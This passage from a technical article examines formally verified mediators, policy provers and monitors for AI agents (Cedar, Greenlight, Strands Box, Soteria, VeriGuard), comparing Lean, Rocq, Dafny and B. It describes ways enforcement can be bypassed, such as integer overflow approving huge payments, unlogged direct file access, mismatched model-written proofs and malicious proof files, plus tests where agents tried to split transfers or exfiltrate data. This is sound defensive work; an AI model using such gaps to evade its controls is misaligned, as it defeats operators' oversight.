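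Google does not claim to have proved that the translation from CEL into Z3's formulas is correct, or that the evaluator that decides real requests is. A mistake in the translation is hard to notice. Suppose the translation treated amounts as whole numbers of unlimited size, while the evaluator used numbers that wrap around to negative values when they overflow. Z3 could then prove that no refund above $500 gets through, even though the evaluator could read a huge amount as negative and allow it.

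In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) warns that subtle mistakes of this kind can silently make an analysis miss violations or report false ones, and that testing rarely finds them. Her framework, written in Lean, therefore includes a verified translation for Cedar.

### OpenShell and Greenlight: policies for a whole sandbox

A sandbox's policy combines rules about networks, files and programs, and the danger often comes from how these rules interact. *Policy Prover*, third-party documentation for a tool based on Z3, gives examples. One setting may make a folder read-only while another makes it writable under a different path. A short list of permitted network connections may still allow a wide range of ports. According to the documentation, the tool translates all these settings into one formula and uses Z3 to check whether any concrete values satisfy a dangerous property. This is the same search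 as for policy B, with the dangerous property in place of "breaks the shop's rule".

Suppose one setting lets an agent read the customer database and another lets it upload files to a public website. Each may be reasonable alone, but together they allow the agent to publish the database. An analysis of the whole policy can find this problem before the agent starts. The analysis doesn't prove that the sandbox enforces the policy, so OpenShell's isolation and the code that intercepts the agent's actions remain in the trusted computing base.

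AWS presented a preview of its Greenlight service in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to find conflicting rules and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. According to Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026), it also looks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the new rules would have blocked.

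The approved policy goes to a gateway or to Strands Box, AWS's open-source sandbox, which checks each call while the agent runs. AWS's public statements differ on how much this guarantees. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, claims agents never break their specified rules. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Bice, speaking for AWS, says the proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. Bice accurately describes what a proof about a policy covers. Garman's claim would also require that the enforcing code is correct and that every action reaches it.

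Strands Box shows how much code that can involve. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), the sandbox sends an agent's actions through four checkpoints, one each for shell commands, Python code, external tools and network traffic. All four write to a shared history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. The rules are written in Dogwood, which AWS's *Temporal policies* describes as compatible with Cedar but able to refer to earlier events in a session.

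Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that this design requires trusting more code, including complex interpreters, than other sandboxes do, and warns that "bugs could mean bypassed policy". AWS wrote the code in Rust, tested it and fuzzed it (fed it large numbers of unusual inputs). None of these methods proves the code correct, so Strands Box may incorrectly enforce a policy even after Greenlight has proved a property of it.

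Even correct code can miss an action. An operator can grant an agent direct access to certain files, and the policy engine neither checks nor records reads of those files. If they include the customer data, reading them won't trigger the rule about later web requests. The operator can prevent this by leaving the customer data off the direct-access list, so that the agent has to read them through the interpreters. Similarly, AWS describes the gateway's enforcement as covering the tool traffic that passes through it.

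### A proof before every action

For a single refund, there is often little to prove. If policy A applies, with its $500 limit, the proof for a $40 refund is that 40 ≤ 500, which any policy engine can check. A separate proof is more useful when it lets a small checker replace a large trusted program, or when it covers a whole plan whose later steps depend on results that aren't known yet.

Erik Meijer, a programming-language researcher, has proposed that an agent write out its plan along with a proof that the plan is safe. A checker examines the proof before the first step runs. Necula and Lee applied the same scheme to packet filters. The Lean-Agent Protocol, which Rashie and Rashi describe in *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), works on individual actions. Each proposed action is translated into a statement in Lean, and the action runs only if Lean accepts a proof of that statement.

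In both designs, the mediator has to construct the proof statement from the same parsed call it later sends to the payment service. Otherwise, an agent could prove that the policy permits a $40 refund and then send $40,000.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* objects that proofs written by models may not match what the system executes. In its design, the system derives constraints from the action itself and passes them to a solver, so nobody writes a proof. The trusted computing base therefore includes the solver, the translation into constraints and the rules, and the design assumes that the agent cannot change or bypass them.

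*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* tested this on two tasks. In the first, agents tried to get around the rules for money transfers by splitting them into steps and by exploiting the rules about rules. No attack succeeded, and the system blocked no legitimate transfer. In the second, an agent spent 12 rounds trying to get data out of a simulated company network, then stopped and acknowledged that it could not reach its goal. The paper reports an average delay of 0.44 milliseconds for the core formal computation in the transfer task, which is negligible beside the time a language model needs to answer. That figure excludes the model's own work and applies to small formulas with known values. A solver can take much longer on harder formulas.

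A safe mediator has to refuse any action for which it has no proof. The policy may forbid the action, the model may have failed to find a proof that exists, or the solver may have run out of time. An agent that is told the reason can stop seeking a proof for a forbidden refund, but try again for a permitted one if the first proof contained a mistake.

The three kinds of proof compare as follows. All of them also depend on complete mediation and on correct evidence.

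| Object of the proof | Moment of the proof | Trusted parts | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mediator's program, for every policy | Before deployment, and again when the program changes | Proof checker, compiler, formal meaning of policies | The program correctly enforces a bad policy |
| One policy, for every proposal | Before each new version of the policy takes effect | Solver, translation into formulas, higher-level rule, the program that enforces the policy | The enforcing program approves something that the policy forbids |
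| One action or plan | Before each action or plan runs | Checker or solver, the policy, the code that states what to prove | A valid proof for an action that a bad policy permits, or no proof for a legitimate action |

### VeriGuard: proofs about generated policy code

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) combines these approaches for sensitive uses of agents such as healthcare. A language model generates the policy as program code, and a verifier checks the code against a safety specification before the system uses it to judge actions. The proof covers that one policy. Because the policy is itself a program, the verifier examines the code that will make the decisions, not just rules that another program has to interpret.

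An operator has to trust the specification but not the generated code, as with proofs written by a model. If the specification stated that gold members never need approval, the verifier would accept policy B.

### Soteria: verified plans and a monitor

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies an agent's plan before it starts and checks each call while it runs. In the paper's example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The agent must first make sure that the customer hasn't already flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking.

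The model writes its plan as a graph, with tool calls between the states and conditions at the branches. Its first plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, cancels if 24 hours or fewer have passed, and otherwise refuses. The plan leaves out the check for flights already flown. Dafny examines every path through the graph, finds one that reaches the cancellation without this check, and rejects the plan before any tool runs. The model receives the diagnosis and can try again, up to eight times.

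For each state of the plan, the verifier keeps a formula Σ, which describes everything known at that point from earlier branches and from what the tools guarantee about their results. It then makes three checks:

- Every tool call has permitted inputs. If the call happens under condition g and the tool requires R, then Σ and g together must imply R.
- The plan can't get stuck. At a branch with conditions g₁ to gₙ, Σ must imply that at least one of them is true. "At most 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours" pass. If the second condition were "more than 25 hours", the plan would have no next step at 25 hours exactly. The verifier also rejects states that no run can reach.
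- Every complete path follows the policy. For this the formal plan keeps a log of calls, their order, their inputs and results, and which results each value came from.

The last check can require, for example, that a refund amount come from the reservation the agent looked up. The proof covers every result that the tools might return, so it is stronger than a proof about one action. It assumes that the tools meet their guarantees.

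A language model carries out the plan, so the agent may still depart from it. The planner also sometimes runs out of attempts, and the system then continues with a plan it has only partly verified. Soteria therefore has a monitor that checks each proposed call against the policy and the calls so far. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look in the plan for another way forward. If a tool's result contradicts the tool's guarantee, the run ends, because the proof about the plan relied on that guarantee.

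He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with four models: 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents. They compared Soteria with an unprotected agent, a language-model judge and two monitors that have no verified plan. The table gives the share of tasks completed without a violation, first for the best of these four alternatives and then for Soteria.

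| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations in any run but, as with LeanGuard, this is nearly true by definition. The researchers also corrected some of the rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

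The success rates are more informative, but they count a completed task as a failure if the agent broke a rule. Compared with no protection, Soteria also raised Claude Opus 4.6's overall completion rate from 64.0% to 88.0% on the airline tasks and from 53.5% to 90.4% on the retail tasks. On Toolathlon, the same model completed 30.2% of tasks without protection, most of them with violations, and only 18.6% with Soteria.

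A further experiment added the parts of Soteria one after another on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations, success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations, success |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13, 44% | 27, 32% |
| Plan verification added | 10, 46% | 24, 32% |
| Reusable sub-plans added | 12, 50% | 22, 38% |
| Monitor added | 0, 60% | 0, 62% |

Verifying the plan barely reduced violations, probably in large part because the agent could ignore it. The monitor prevented the rest, and Dafny's proofs cover the plans, not the monitor's code. The experiment has no version with a monitor and an unverified plan, so it doesn't show how much the proofs add once a monitor is present.

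The sub-plans are verified building blocks for standard procedures such as cancellation. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the permitted attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

Verifying a plan can ensure that it includes a required action, which a monitor can't do by blocking calls. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file again after writing it. Soteria checks beforehand that every successful path through the plan includes the second read, and checks at the end of the task whether any such requirement is still unmet.

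Planning costs extra on the airline and retail tasks because the model writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without protection. With GPT-5.4-mini, the cost roughly quadrupled, from $0.03 to $0.125. Each Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and the average cost with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from $0.97 to $0.43. He et al. attribute the saving to fewer wasted steps and to blocking forbidden calls early.

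## Lean, Rocq, Dafny and B compared

Soteria verifies plans with Dafny, while LeanGuard, Agenra and Tether use Lean. Rocq, a proof assistant formerly known as Coq, and B, a method that engineers have used mainly for railway software, are older tools that could do the same work. All four can prove that the payment mediator stays within its budget. They differ more in how they turn the proved text into a running program, and therefore in which software must be trusted.

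### The same reservation in four languages

When an agent proposes a payment of a, the mediator adds a to the held sum H if C + H + a ≤ 100, and otherwise leaves H unchanged. The obligation is that C + H ≤ 100 still holds afterwards. In Lean, a function computes the new held sum and a theorem states the obligation:

```lean
def reserve (c h a : Nat) : Nat :=
  if c + h + a ≤ 100 then h + a else h

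theorem reserve_safe (c h a : Nat) (inv : c + h ≤ 100) :
    c + reserve c h a ≤ 100 := by
  unfold reserve
  split <;> omega
```

`Nat` contains the whole numbers from zero upwards, so a payment can't be negative. The last two lines are the proof, which a person has to write. `unfold` replaces `reserve` with its definition, `split` divides the proof into the approval and refusal cases, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, proves both.

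The Rocq version is almost the same:

```coq
Definition reserve (c h a : nat) : nat :=
  if c + h + a <=? 100 then h + a else h.
```

Lemma reserve_safe : forall c h a,
  c + h <= 100 -> c + reserve c h a <= 100.
Proof.
  intros c h a inv. unfold reserve.
  destruct (Nat.leb_spec (c + h + a) 100); lia.
Qed.
```

Here `destruct` separates the cases and `lia` does the arithmetic. `Qed` marks the end of the proof and, as *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) explains, makes Rocq check that the steps above it produced a proof of the lemma.

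The Dafny version states the obligation as part of the method:

```dafny
method Reserve(c: nat, h: nat, a: nat) returns (h': nat)
  requires c + h <= 100
  ensures c + h' <= 100
{
  if c + h + a <= 100 { h' := h + a; } else { h' := h; }
}
```

The method may assume the `requires` line and must establish the `ensures` line. It contains no proof text. According to the draft Dafny manual (2022), Dafny's verifier runs on Boogie, an intermediate verification system, and the solver Z3.

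A B machine describes a state and the operations that change it:

```
MACHINE Mediator
VARIABLES c, h
INVARIANT c : NATURAL & h : NATURAL & c + h <= 100
INITIALISATION c := 0 || h := 0
OPERATIONS
  reserve(a) =
    PRE a : NATURAL THEN
      IF c + h + a <= 100 THEN h := h + a END
    END
END
```

The B tools derive the proof obligations from the machine, so nobody has to write them. *B Method* (Franceschino, 2017), a set of slides on proof assistants, describes an automatic prover that repeatedly applies rules and splits cases. A person proves the remaining obligations with interactive commands.

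If the programmer forgets `h`, the guard becomes the faulty C + a ≤ 100 from the earlier example, and all four proofs fail.

The example is easy to prove because it needs only simple arithmetic. A mediator that stores a journal also needs facts about lists, such as how adding an entry changes the sum of all entries. In Lean and Rocq, a person usually proves such a fact by induction. In Dafny, the solver may prove it alone or need a hint. *Example of Axiomatizaton and Trigger-based rewriting* describes a sorting program in which people had to assert that a non-empty sequence equals its first element followed by the rest. Z3 needs this obvious fact stated because it applies its built-in rules about sequences only when certain patterns appear in the formula, and the assertion supplies the pattern.

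All four versions also assume that the caller meets certain conditions. These are expressed by the hypothesis `inv` in the Lean theorem, `requires` in Dafny and `PRE` in B. Dafny normally doesn't check `requires` when the compiled program runs, so ordinary Python code could call the method with c + h = 150, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing. The code that connects the mediator to the agent therefore has to ensure that these conditions hold.

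### From the proof to the running program

In Lean, `reserve` is already a program. Lean's compiler translates it to C, and a C compiler produces the machine code. The theorem is about the definition in the source file, so it holds for the machine code only if both compilers preserve the definition's meaning. Shivakumar and colleagues run Agenra's decision core this way. The core also processes each tool's result before the agent receives a reference to it.

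A programmer can also tell Lean to run other code in place of a definition, usually for speed. The attribute `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function, and `extern` substitutes one written in a language such as C. If someone replaced `reserve` with a C function that ignored `h`, Lean would still accept `reserve_safe`, because the theorem is about the original definition.

Rocq users normally extract their programs, which removes the proofs and translates the remaining functions into OCaml, Haskell or Scheme. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) examines this step for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq. Some Rocq programs have no valid type in OCaml, so the extractor inserts `Obj.magic`, a function that makes OCaml accept them. OCaml's type checker then can't catch a mistake the extractor makes there.

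Hand-written code around the extracted program adds to the trusted base. For CompCert, *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists as trusted the OCaml code that reads command-line options, the code that expands certain instructions at the end of compilation, Rocq, the extractor, and OCaml's compiler and runtime. *QED at Large* (2020) describes compilers for Rocq programs that come with proofs, such as CertiCoq and Œuf, which can replace extraction but can be more restrictive and less convenient.

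Dafny's compiler produces code in several mainstream languages. The reference manual lists C#, Java, JavaScript, Go and C++, and Moon and Varshney used Python for their framework. Each language needs a supporting runtime library. Programmers connect a Dafny program to other code through declarations marked `:extern` and must write the connecting code by hand.

*Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how AWS built a new engine to decide whether its customers' policies allow a request. The team wrote the engine in Dafny and compiled it to Java. They wanted the Java to read like code written by a person, so that engineers could debug it and would trust it. Before deployment, they compared the new engine's behaviour with 10¹⁵ samples from production, because the proofs couldn't show whether the specification matched what the existing system did.

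In B, the engineer develops the program through a series of refinements. The first machine may use preconditions, simultaneous assignments and choices such as "any number below 20", but no loops. The final version, called the implementation, may use loops and sequences of commands, but no open choices. For the payment mediator, the first machine could be the one above. A refinement could replace `h` with a journal, and its invariant would state that the pending entries add up to `h`. The implementation could store the journal in an array and loop over it. The engineer must prove that each version refines the one before. A translator then turns the implementation into C or Ada.

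| Tool | Accepts the proof | Produces the running program | Entry points for unproved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Kernel | Lean's compiler and runtime, C compiler | `implemented_by`, `extern` |
| Rocq | Kernel | Extractor; compiler and runtime of OCaml, Haskell or Scheme | Replacement code for extracted definitions, foreign functions |
| Dafny | Translation into formulas, Boogie, Z3 | Dafny's compiler and runtime library; compiler and runtime of the target language | `:extern` |
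| B | Prover and its rules | Translator; C or Ada compiler | Machines whose code people write by hand |

Everything in the last three columns belongs to the trusted computing base, as do the operating system and the hardware. Lean and Rocq proofs require less trust than Dafny's because a small kernel checks them. Lean and Rocq have no such advantage for the running program, since a wrong translation by Lean's compiler would do as much damage as one by Dafny's.

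### When the numbers are too big

The numbers in the proofs have no upper limit, but many programs store numbers in a fixed amount of memory. By default, Rocq's extractor represents the `nat` value 45,000 as a chain of 45,000 elements, which is very slow. Programmers therefore often tell the extractor to use OCaml's built-in `int` instead. The Rocq manual warns that `nat` can contain values too large for `int` and leaves it to the user to rule out an overflow.

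Suppose a programmer does this for the payment mediator and also replaces addition and comparison with OCaml's own operators. On a 64-bit computer, the largest `int` is 4,611,686,018,427,387,903. If C + H is 60 and an agent proposes a payment equal to the largest `int`, the sum in the guard overflows to a large negative number, which is below 100, so the mediator approves the payment. The lemma in Rocq is still true because it is about `nat`, which has no maximum and so cannot overflow.

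One fix is to write the guard as a ≤ 100 − (C + H). The invariant keeps the right-hand side between 0 and 100, so nothing overflows. The parser could also reject amounts above some limit, or the programmer could use an OCaml library for integers of unlimited size.

In Rocq's `nat`, 3 − 5 is 0 because the type has no negative numbers, while OCaml computes −2. The textbook chapter *Extracting OCaml from Rocq* warns that replacing one subtraction with the other could cause serious confusion. The two agree in the repaired guard only because C + H never exceeds 100.

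The other tools make this mistake harder. Compiled Lean programs switch to a larger representation when a `Nat` outgrows the machine's integers. Lean's fixed-size types, such as `UInt64`, overflow in the logic too, so a proof has to account for overflow. Dafny's `nat` is also unlimited. If a programmer declares a bounded number type for speed, Dafny requires a proof that every result fits, and would reject `c + h + a` in the original guard unless `a` had a limit. In B, `NATURAL` has no upper limit, while `NAT` values must fit the machine. Variables in an implementation need bounded types, so a proof must show that their values fit.

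### Finding what nobody has proved

A proof can pass the checker and still depend on something its author only assumed. Koomullil's axiom audit catches this in Lean. The command `#print axioms` searches all the lemmas that a theorem depends on, whereas the check marks in Lean's editor appear even if the proof uses an earlier lemma that contains `sorry`.

Lean's reference manual recommends different checks for honest mistakes and for attempts to deceive, and it puts unreviewed proofs from AI systems in the second group. Simply building a Lean file can run arbitrary code, so a malicious proof could attack the computer that checks it or change how Lean reads the theorem. The strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator:

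1. A trusted person writes the theorem in a separate file.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the proof is for the trusted theorem and runs it through Lean's kernel, an independent checker called nanoda, or both.

Using both checkers protects against a flaw in one of them, such as the kernel bug fixed in July 2026. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another independent checker, which can check Lean's whole mathematical library and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original. It is written in Lean, so Carneiro could also prove parts of it correct.

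Some Lean proofs rely on the result of running compiled code, which is fast but requires trusting the compiler. Until version 4.28, all such proofs shared one general axiom. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced a change that gives each such computation its own axiom, so an auditor can see exactly which results were accepted without proof.

An axiom audit doesn't find `extern` or `implemented_by` on the mediator's own functions, because these attributes change the running program but not the proof. A reviewer has to search the source code for them.

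Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`, which lists the axioms and unfinished proofs behind a theorem. Extraction needs its own check. If a function exists only as an axiom, the extracted program contains an error at that point until someone supplies real code, which Rocq copies in without checking.

In Dafny, the statement `assume` makes the verifier accept a condition without proof, and the command `dafny audit` reports such assumptions. The manual page on linuxmanpag.es lists a stricter option, `/noCheating:1`, under which Dafny tries to prove every assumption. Dafny also accepts the postconditions of a method without a body, and Moon and Varshney represent the language model as such a method. If a payment mediator did the same and someone added `ensures a <= 10`, Dafny would assume that the model never proposes more than 10, and the proof would no longer cover a hostile model.

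B has no small proof checker. Franceschino describes a prover with about 10,000 lines of rules, to which users can add their own, and sums this up as "No safe core". In his example, a user adds a rule that turns any statement P into "true", and the prover can then prove anything. Users can prove a rule before adding it, so an audit of a B project has to include every added rule and its proof.

### Cedar: a proved model and a separate program

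Unlike Agenra, AWS's policy language Cedar uses separate code for proofs and production. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) describes two programs that should always give the same answers. The team proves theorems about a short model in Lean, while the production engine is written in Rust.

They considered running the C code that Lean generates, which would have let them prove that the deployed program matches the model. They rejected this because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many common libraries, and engineers would have to trace failures through generated C code. C also isn't memory-safe, so a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security vulnerability. Verifying the Rust code directly wasn't practical either, because the tools supported only parts of Rust and its standard library.

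The model of the evaluator, authorizer and validator, including its data structures, has 1,673 lines. The evaluator computes whether a policy's conditions hold. The authorizer combines the results and allows a request if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. The validator checks policies before use against a schema, which describes the data they can refer to. The production code has 15,693 lines, partly because it includes a parser, optimisations and helpful error messages.

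The team proved seven properties of the model. Four concern the decision: a `forbid` overrides every `permit`, a request without a `permit` is denied, every approval comes from some `permit`, and the order of the policies doesn't matter. The fifth lets the engine consider only the policies relevant to a request. The other two are that a validated policy never causes a type error and that every function terminates.

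The property about type errors matters for safety because Cedar ignores a policy whose evaluation fails. If an order lacks the shop's fraud flag, Cedar skips the `forbid` policy that reads the flag, and another policy may allow the refund. Cedar's validator can prevent this if the schema requires the flag and the shop's data follow the schema.

### How the team compares the two programs

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs and checks whether their outputs differ. For Cedar, a generator first creates a schema, then data that follow it, and then policies and requests that refer to those data. If it created all of these independently, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mostly exercise error handling. Each test target runs for six hours a day, and most receive millions of inputs in that time.

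Many tests were weak at first because, in a typical run, 35.5% of the policy conditions from the main generator were just "true" or "false". The team added a generator for more varied expressions, which reduced the share to 9.7%.

The proofs exposed 4 bugs, all in the validator. One was an input on which it would never finish. The tests found another 21:

| Test | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Rust and Lean authorizers agree | 6 |
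| Rust and Lean validators agree | 4 |
| Printing a policy and parsing it again gives the same policy | 6 |
| Formatting a policy preserves it | 2 |
| Validated policies cause no type errors | 3 |

Only the tests in the first two rows compare Rust with Lean. Those in the other three check properties of the Rust code directly, mainly because the parser and formatter have no Lean model. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, 2024) reports slightly different counts, with 25 bugs found by differential testing and 4 by failed proofs.

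The model was sometimes wrong. It rejected `::`, a valid internet address that the Rust program accepted. In another case, the Rust program accepted an address format that the model rejected. The two programs also gave different lengths for some strings, because one counted bytes and the other counted characters, and the team eventually removed the string length feature from the language.

The tests also missed some bugs. The most worrying was in Rust's version of `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group, because a mistake there can change who gets access. The generator never produced an input that triggered it. The tests missed crashes on malformed policies too, because the generator produced only well-formed ones.

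A mediator that faces attackers needs particular care here. In the overflow example, with C + H = 60, only the 60 largest values of `int` get past the guard, so purely random tests would almost never include one. Many testing tools deliberately try extreme values, but an attacker who has read the code can choose the right amount at once. A proof about the integers the program actually uses would find the problem regardless of which inputs were tested.

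### Cedar's move to Lean and its use for agents

*Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* reports that the first Cedar model was written in Dafny. The team later rebuilt it in Lean. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* says the team chose Lean because its programs run fast, it has extensive libraries and its trusted base is small. The post doesn't compare Lean with Dafny, so the move isn't evidence that Dafny had failed. Speed matters because every test runs the model. The Lean model averages about 5 microseconds per test, compared with 7 for the Rust program. AWS releases a new version of Cedar only when the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

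Since March 2026, AWS has offered Cedar policies for agents' tool calls as a regular product. According to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Amazon says it uses Lean to prove the correctness of the policy language behind this product. That is fair for the proofs about the Lean model, but the Rust engine remains in the trusted computing base, and the evidence that it matches the model comes from testing.

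Cedar also covers less than the payment mediator. It takes a request and some data and returns a decision, but it changes nothing. A Cedar policy could test whether C + H + a ≤ 100 if the application supplied C and H. The application would still have to add a to H before the next request arrives, and Cedar's theorems don't cover that step.

### Mashin: a mediator in Rocq

Rocq also has a mediator for language-model workflows. *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (McCann, 2026) describes the proofs behind Mashin, a commercial system from McCann's own company. The formal model has 14 kinds of operation, such as calling a language model, requesting a web page or using a database. A program is safe in this model if a separate successful check comes before each external effect.

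McCann's main theorem is that every program in the model is safe in this sense when Mashin's governance layer runs it. This is a version of complete mediation, proved inside the model. But the theorem doesn't restrict what the checks decide. A check that approved every payment would satisfy it, so a spending limit would need a separate proof. The theorem also can't cover code that reaches the network outside the model.

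Mashin runs some of the proved functions. Rocq extracts them to OCaml, and the system calls them through an unverified bridge written in C. If the OCaml library isn't available, the system falls back on a separate Elixir implementation. McCann therefore also uses differential testing, and more than 70,000 random inputs produced no disagreement between the extracted code, the Elixir implementation and an Elixir version of the specification. In an earlier round of tests, the 188th input exposed a real bug in how the system handled permissions.

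The model and the running system still differ in one visible way. A refused program never finishes in the model, while the running system detects a refusal through a time limit. The checks add almost no time. Over 50 runs, the median was 0.23 milliseconds with them and 0.24 without. These results come from the company's own researcher. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), an earlier paper on the same system, proves three of its five main results in Rocq and the other two only on paper.

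### B and driverless trains

The case for using B for mediators rests on its use in other safety-critical software, above all in railways. Jean-Raymond Abrial invented B after starting the specification language Z. Franceschino describes Z as good for specifications but not for developing programs, and B fills that gap through refinement. Abrial published the standard account, *The B-Book*, in 1996. The company CLEARSY develops the main tool, Atelier B, with industry and researchers.

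The best-known B project is the software for Line 14 of the Paris Metro, whose driverless trains started running in October 1998. In his slides, Franceschino gives 110,000 lines of B, 87,000 lines of Ada and 29,000 lemmas, though these second-hand figures may not be exact. He also reports that by 2017 nobody had found a bug and the software was still in version 1.0. Engineers have used B for braking systems and platform doors too.

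This record shows that refinement works for programs far larger than a typical mediator, and over many years of use. But a proved program can still follow a wrong specification, so the record doesn't justify the promise in Atelier B's *Presentation of the B method* of software that is "contractually guaranteed to be fault-free". The train software also stayed at version 1.0 for almost twenty years, so it offers little evidence about how well B copes with rules that change often, such as a shop agent's refund policy that changes every month.

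## Whether the proved rule is the intended one

A refund policy that changes every month needs a new formal rule every month, and each time somebody can write down something other than what the shop meant. The main objection to verified mediators starts from this possibility:

1. The proof shows that every approved action satisfies the formal rule.
2. People care about the intended rule.
3. Nothing in the proof connects the formal rule to the intended one.
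4. Therefore, the proof gives people no assurance about what they care about.

The proof covers every approved action if the trusted computing base works. People care about the intended rule, though, and how closely the formal rule matches it varies a lot. "Never spend more than 100 from this account" loses almost nothing when it is written as C ≤ 100. "Give refunds when it is fair" has no exact meaning until the shop decides what counts as fair, so writing the formal rule is partly a way of making that decision.

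Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *IronSpec* that a specification expresses what its developer wants, so nobody can prove it correct. They cite a manual study that found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, all in the specifications, the verification tools or the unverified code around the proved programs.

A proof still reduces what people have to check from a whole program to a specification, which is usually much shorter and can be tested. How much assurance they get depends on how well those tests work.

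### Four ways to get a rule wrong

A program can satisfy its specification and still be wrong if the specification omits a rule. Goldweber and colleagues give the example of a sorting program that must only produce output in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, which doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. They found the same fault in a verified encryption library from AWS. An `Encrypt` function that returned a single zero byte for every message would have satisfied its specification, though the library itself appeared to work correctly. Similarly, a proof that refunds never exceed the price doesn't prevent a mediator from sending the money to a stranger's card.

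Suppose the shop accepts refund requests within 30 days of delivery, but a language model translates this into a formal rule that counts 30 days from the order. A customer whose parcel took ten days to arrive then has only 20 days to request a refund. Language models often make mistakes of this kind. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

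In January 2022, the company Notional Finance found that attackers could exploit a verified program it was already running on a blockchain to spend the same money twice. According to Goldweber and colleagues, part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof could succeed even if the program was faulty. The document rule in *Containment Verification* had the same defect.

A rule can be too strict. If the sorting specification required the output to equal the input, no correct sorting program could satisfy it. Yu and colleagues found a candidate rule for their retail agent that, if enforced naively, would have prevented the agent from completing any conversation successfully.

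Customers soon complain about a mediator that refuses everything. The other three faults can stay hidden until money is missing, so they need deliberate tests.

### When a language model writes the specification

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss specifications written by models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification and security audits and so benefits if customers conclude that models still need expert help. But most of their evidence comes from other research groups.

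Tolmach and Klaus's post responds to Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the code of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. He reported 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but distinguish finding bugs from proving that a program is correct. If a language model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, the proof checker confirms only that the proof matches the other two.

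The formal model may not describe the program. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that lets several computers agree on a shared record. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading language models, such specifications scored almost 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

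A theorem can also differ from what people meant. Researchers asked a model to formalize the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct result is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition can never hold and the false statement becomes provable. In another study cited by Tolmach and Klaus, 89.5% of an agent's formalizations of graduate-level mathematics compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful.

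Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, measures the problem for a system called EG-VAR, which answers questions about tables. A language model turns each question into a Lean statement, looks up values with tools and proposes a proof. The system labels an answer "verified" only if Lean accepts the proof and the evidence comes from recorded tool calls. A summary, *EG-VAR*, divides verified but wrong answers into three classes:

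- Attestation gaps, where the evidence doesn't come from a recorded tool call.
- Deduction gaps, where a step of the reasoning is invalid.
- Formalizer mistakes, where the Lean statement asks something other than the question.

Ren's two theorems rule out unsupported evidence and invalid steps if the trusted parts work correctly, but no theorem rules out formalizer mistakes. With Lean statements prepared in advance, EG-VAR answered all 120 test questions correctly. When a model translated the questions itself, it made formalizer mistakes on four questions (3.3%) with Claude Sonnet and two (1.7%) with Claude Opus. The questions were selected for being unambiguous, so the rates could be higher in ordinary use. The guarantee also doesn't cover corrupted data or wrong assumptions about a table, such as reading a column of thousands as single units.

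A mediator's policy needs translating only once per version, so people have time to review it. But a mistake in the policy affects every decision until somebody finds it.

### Reviewing and testing a specification

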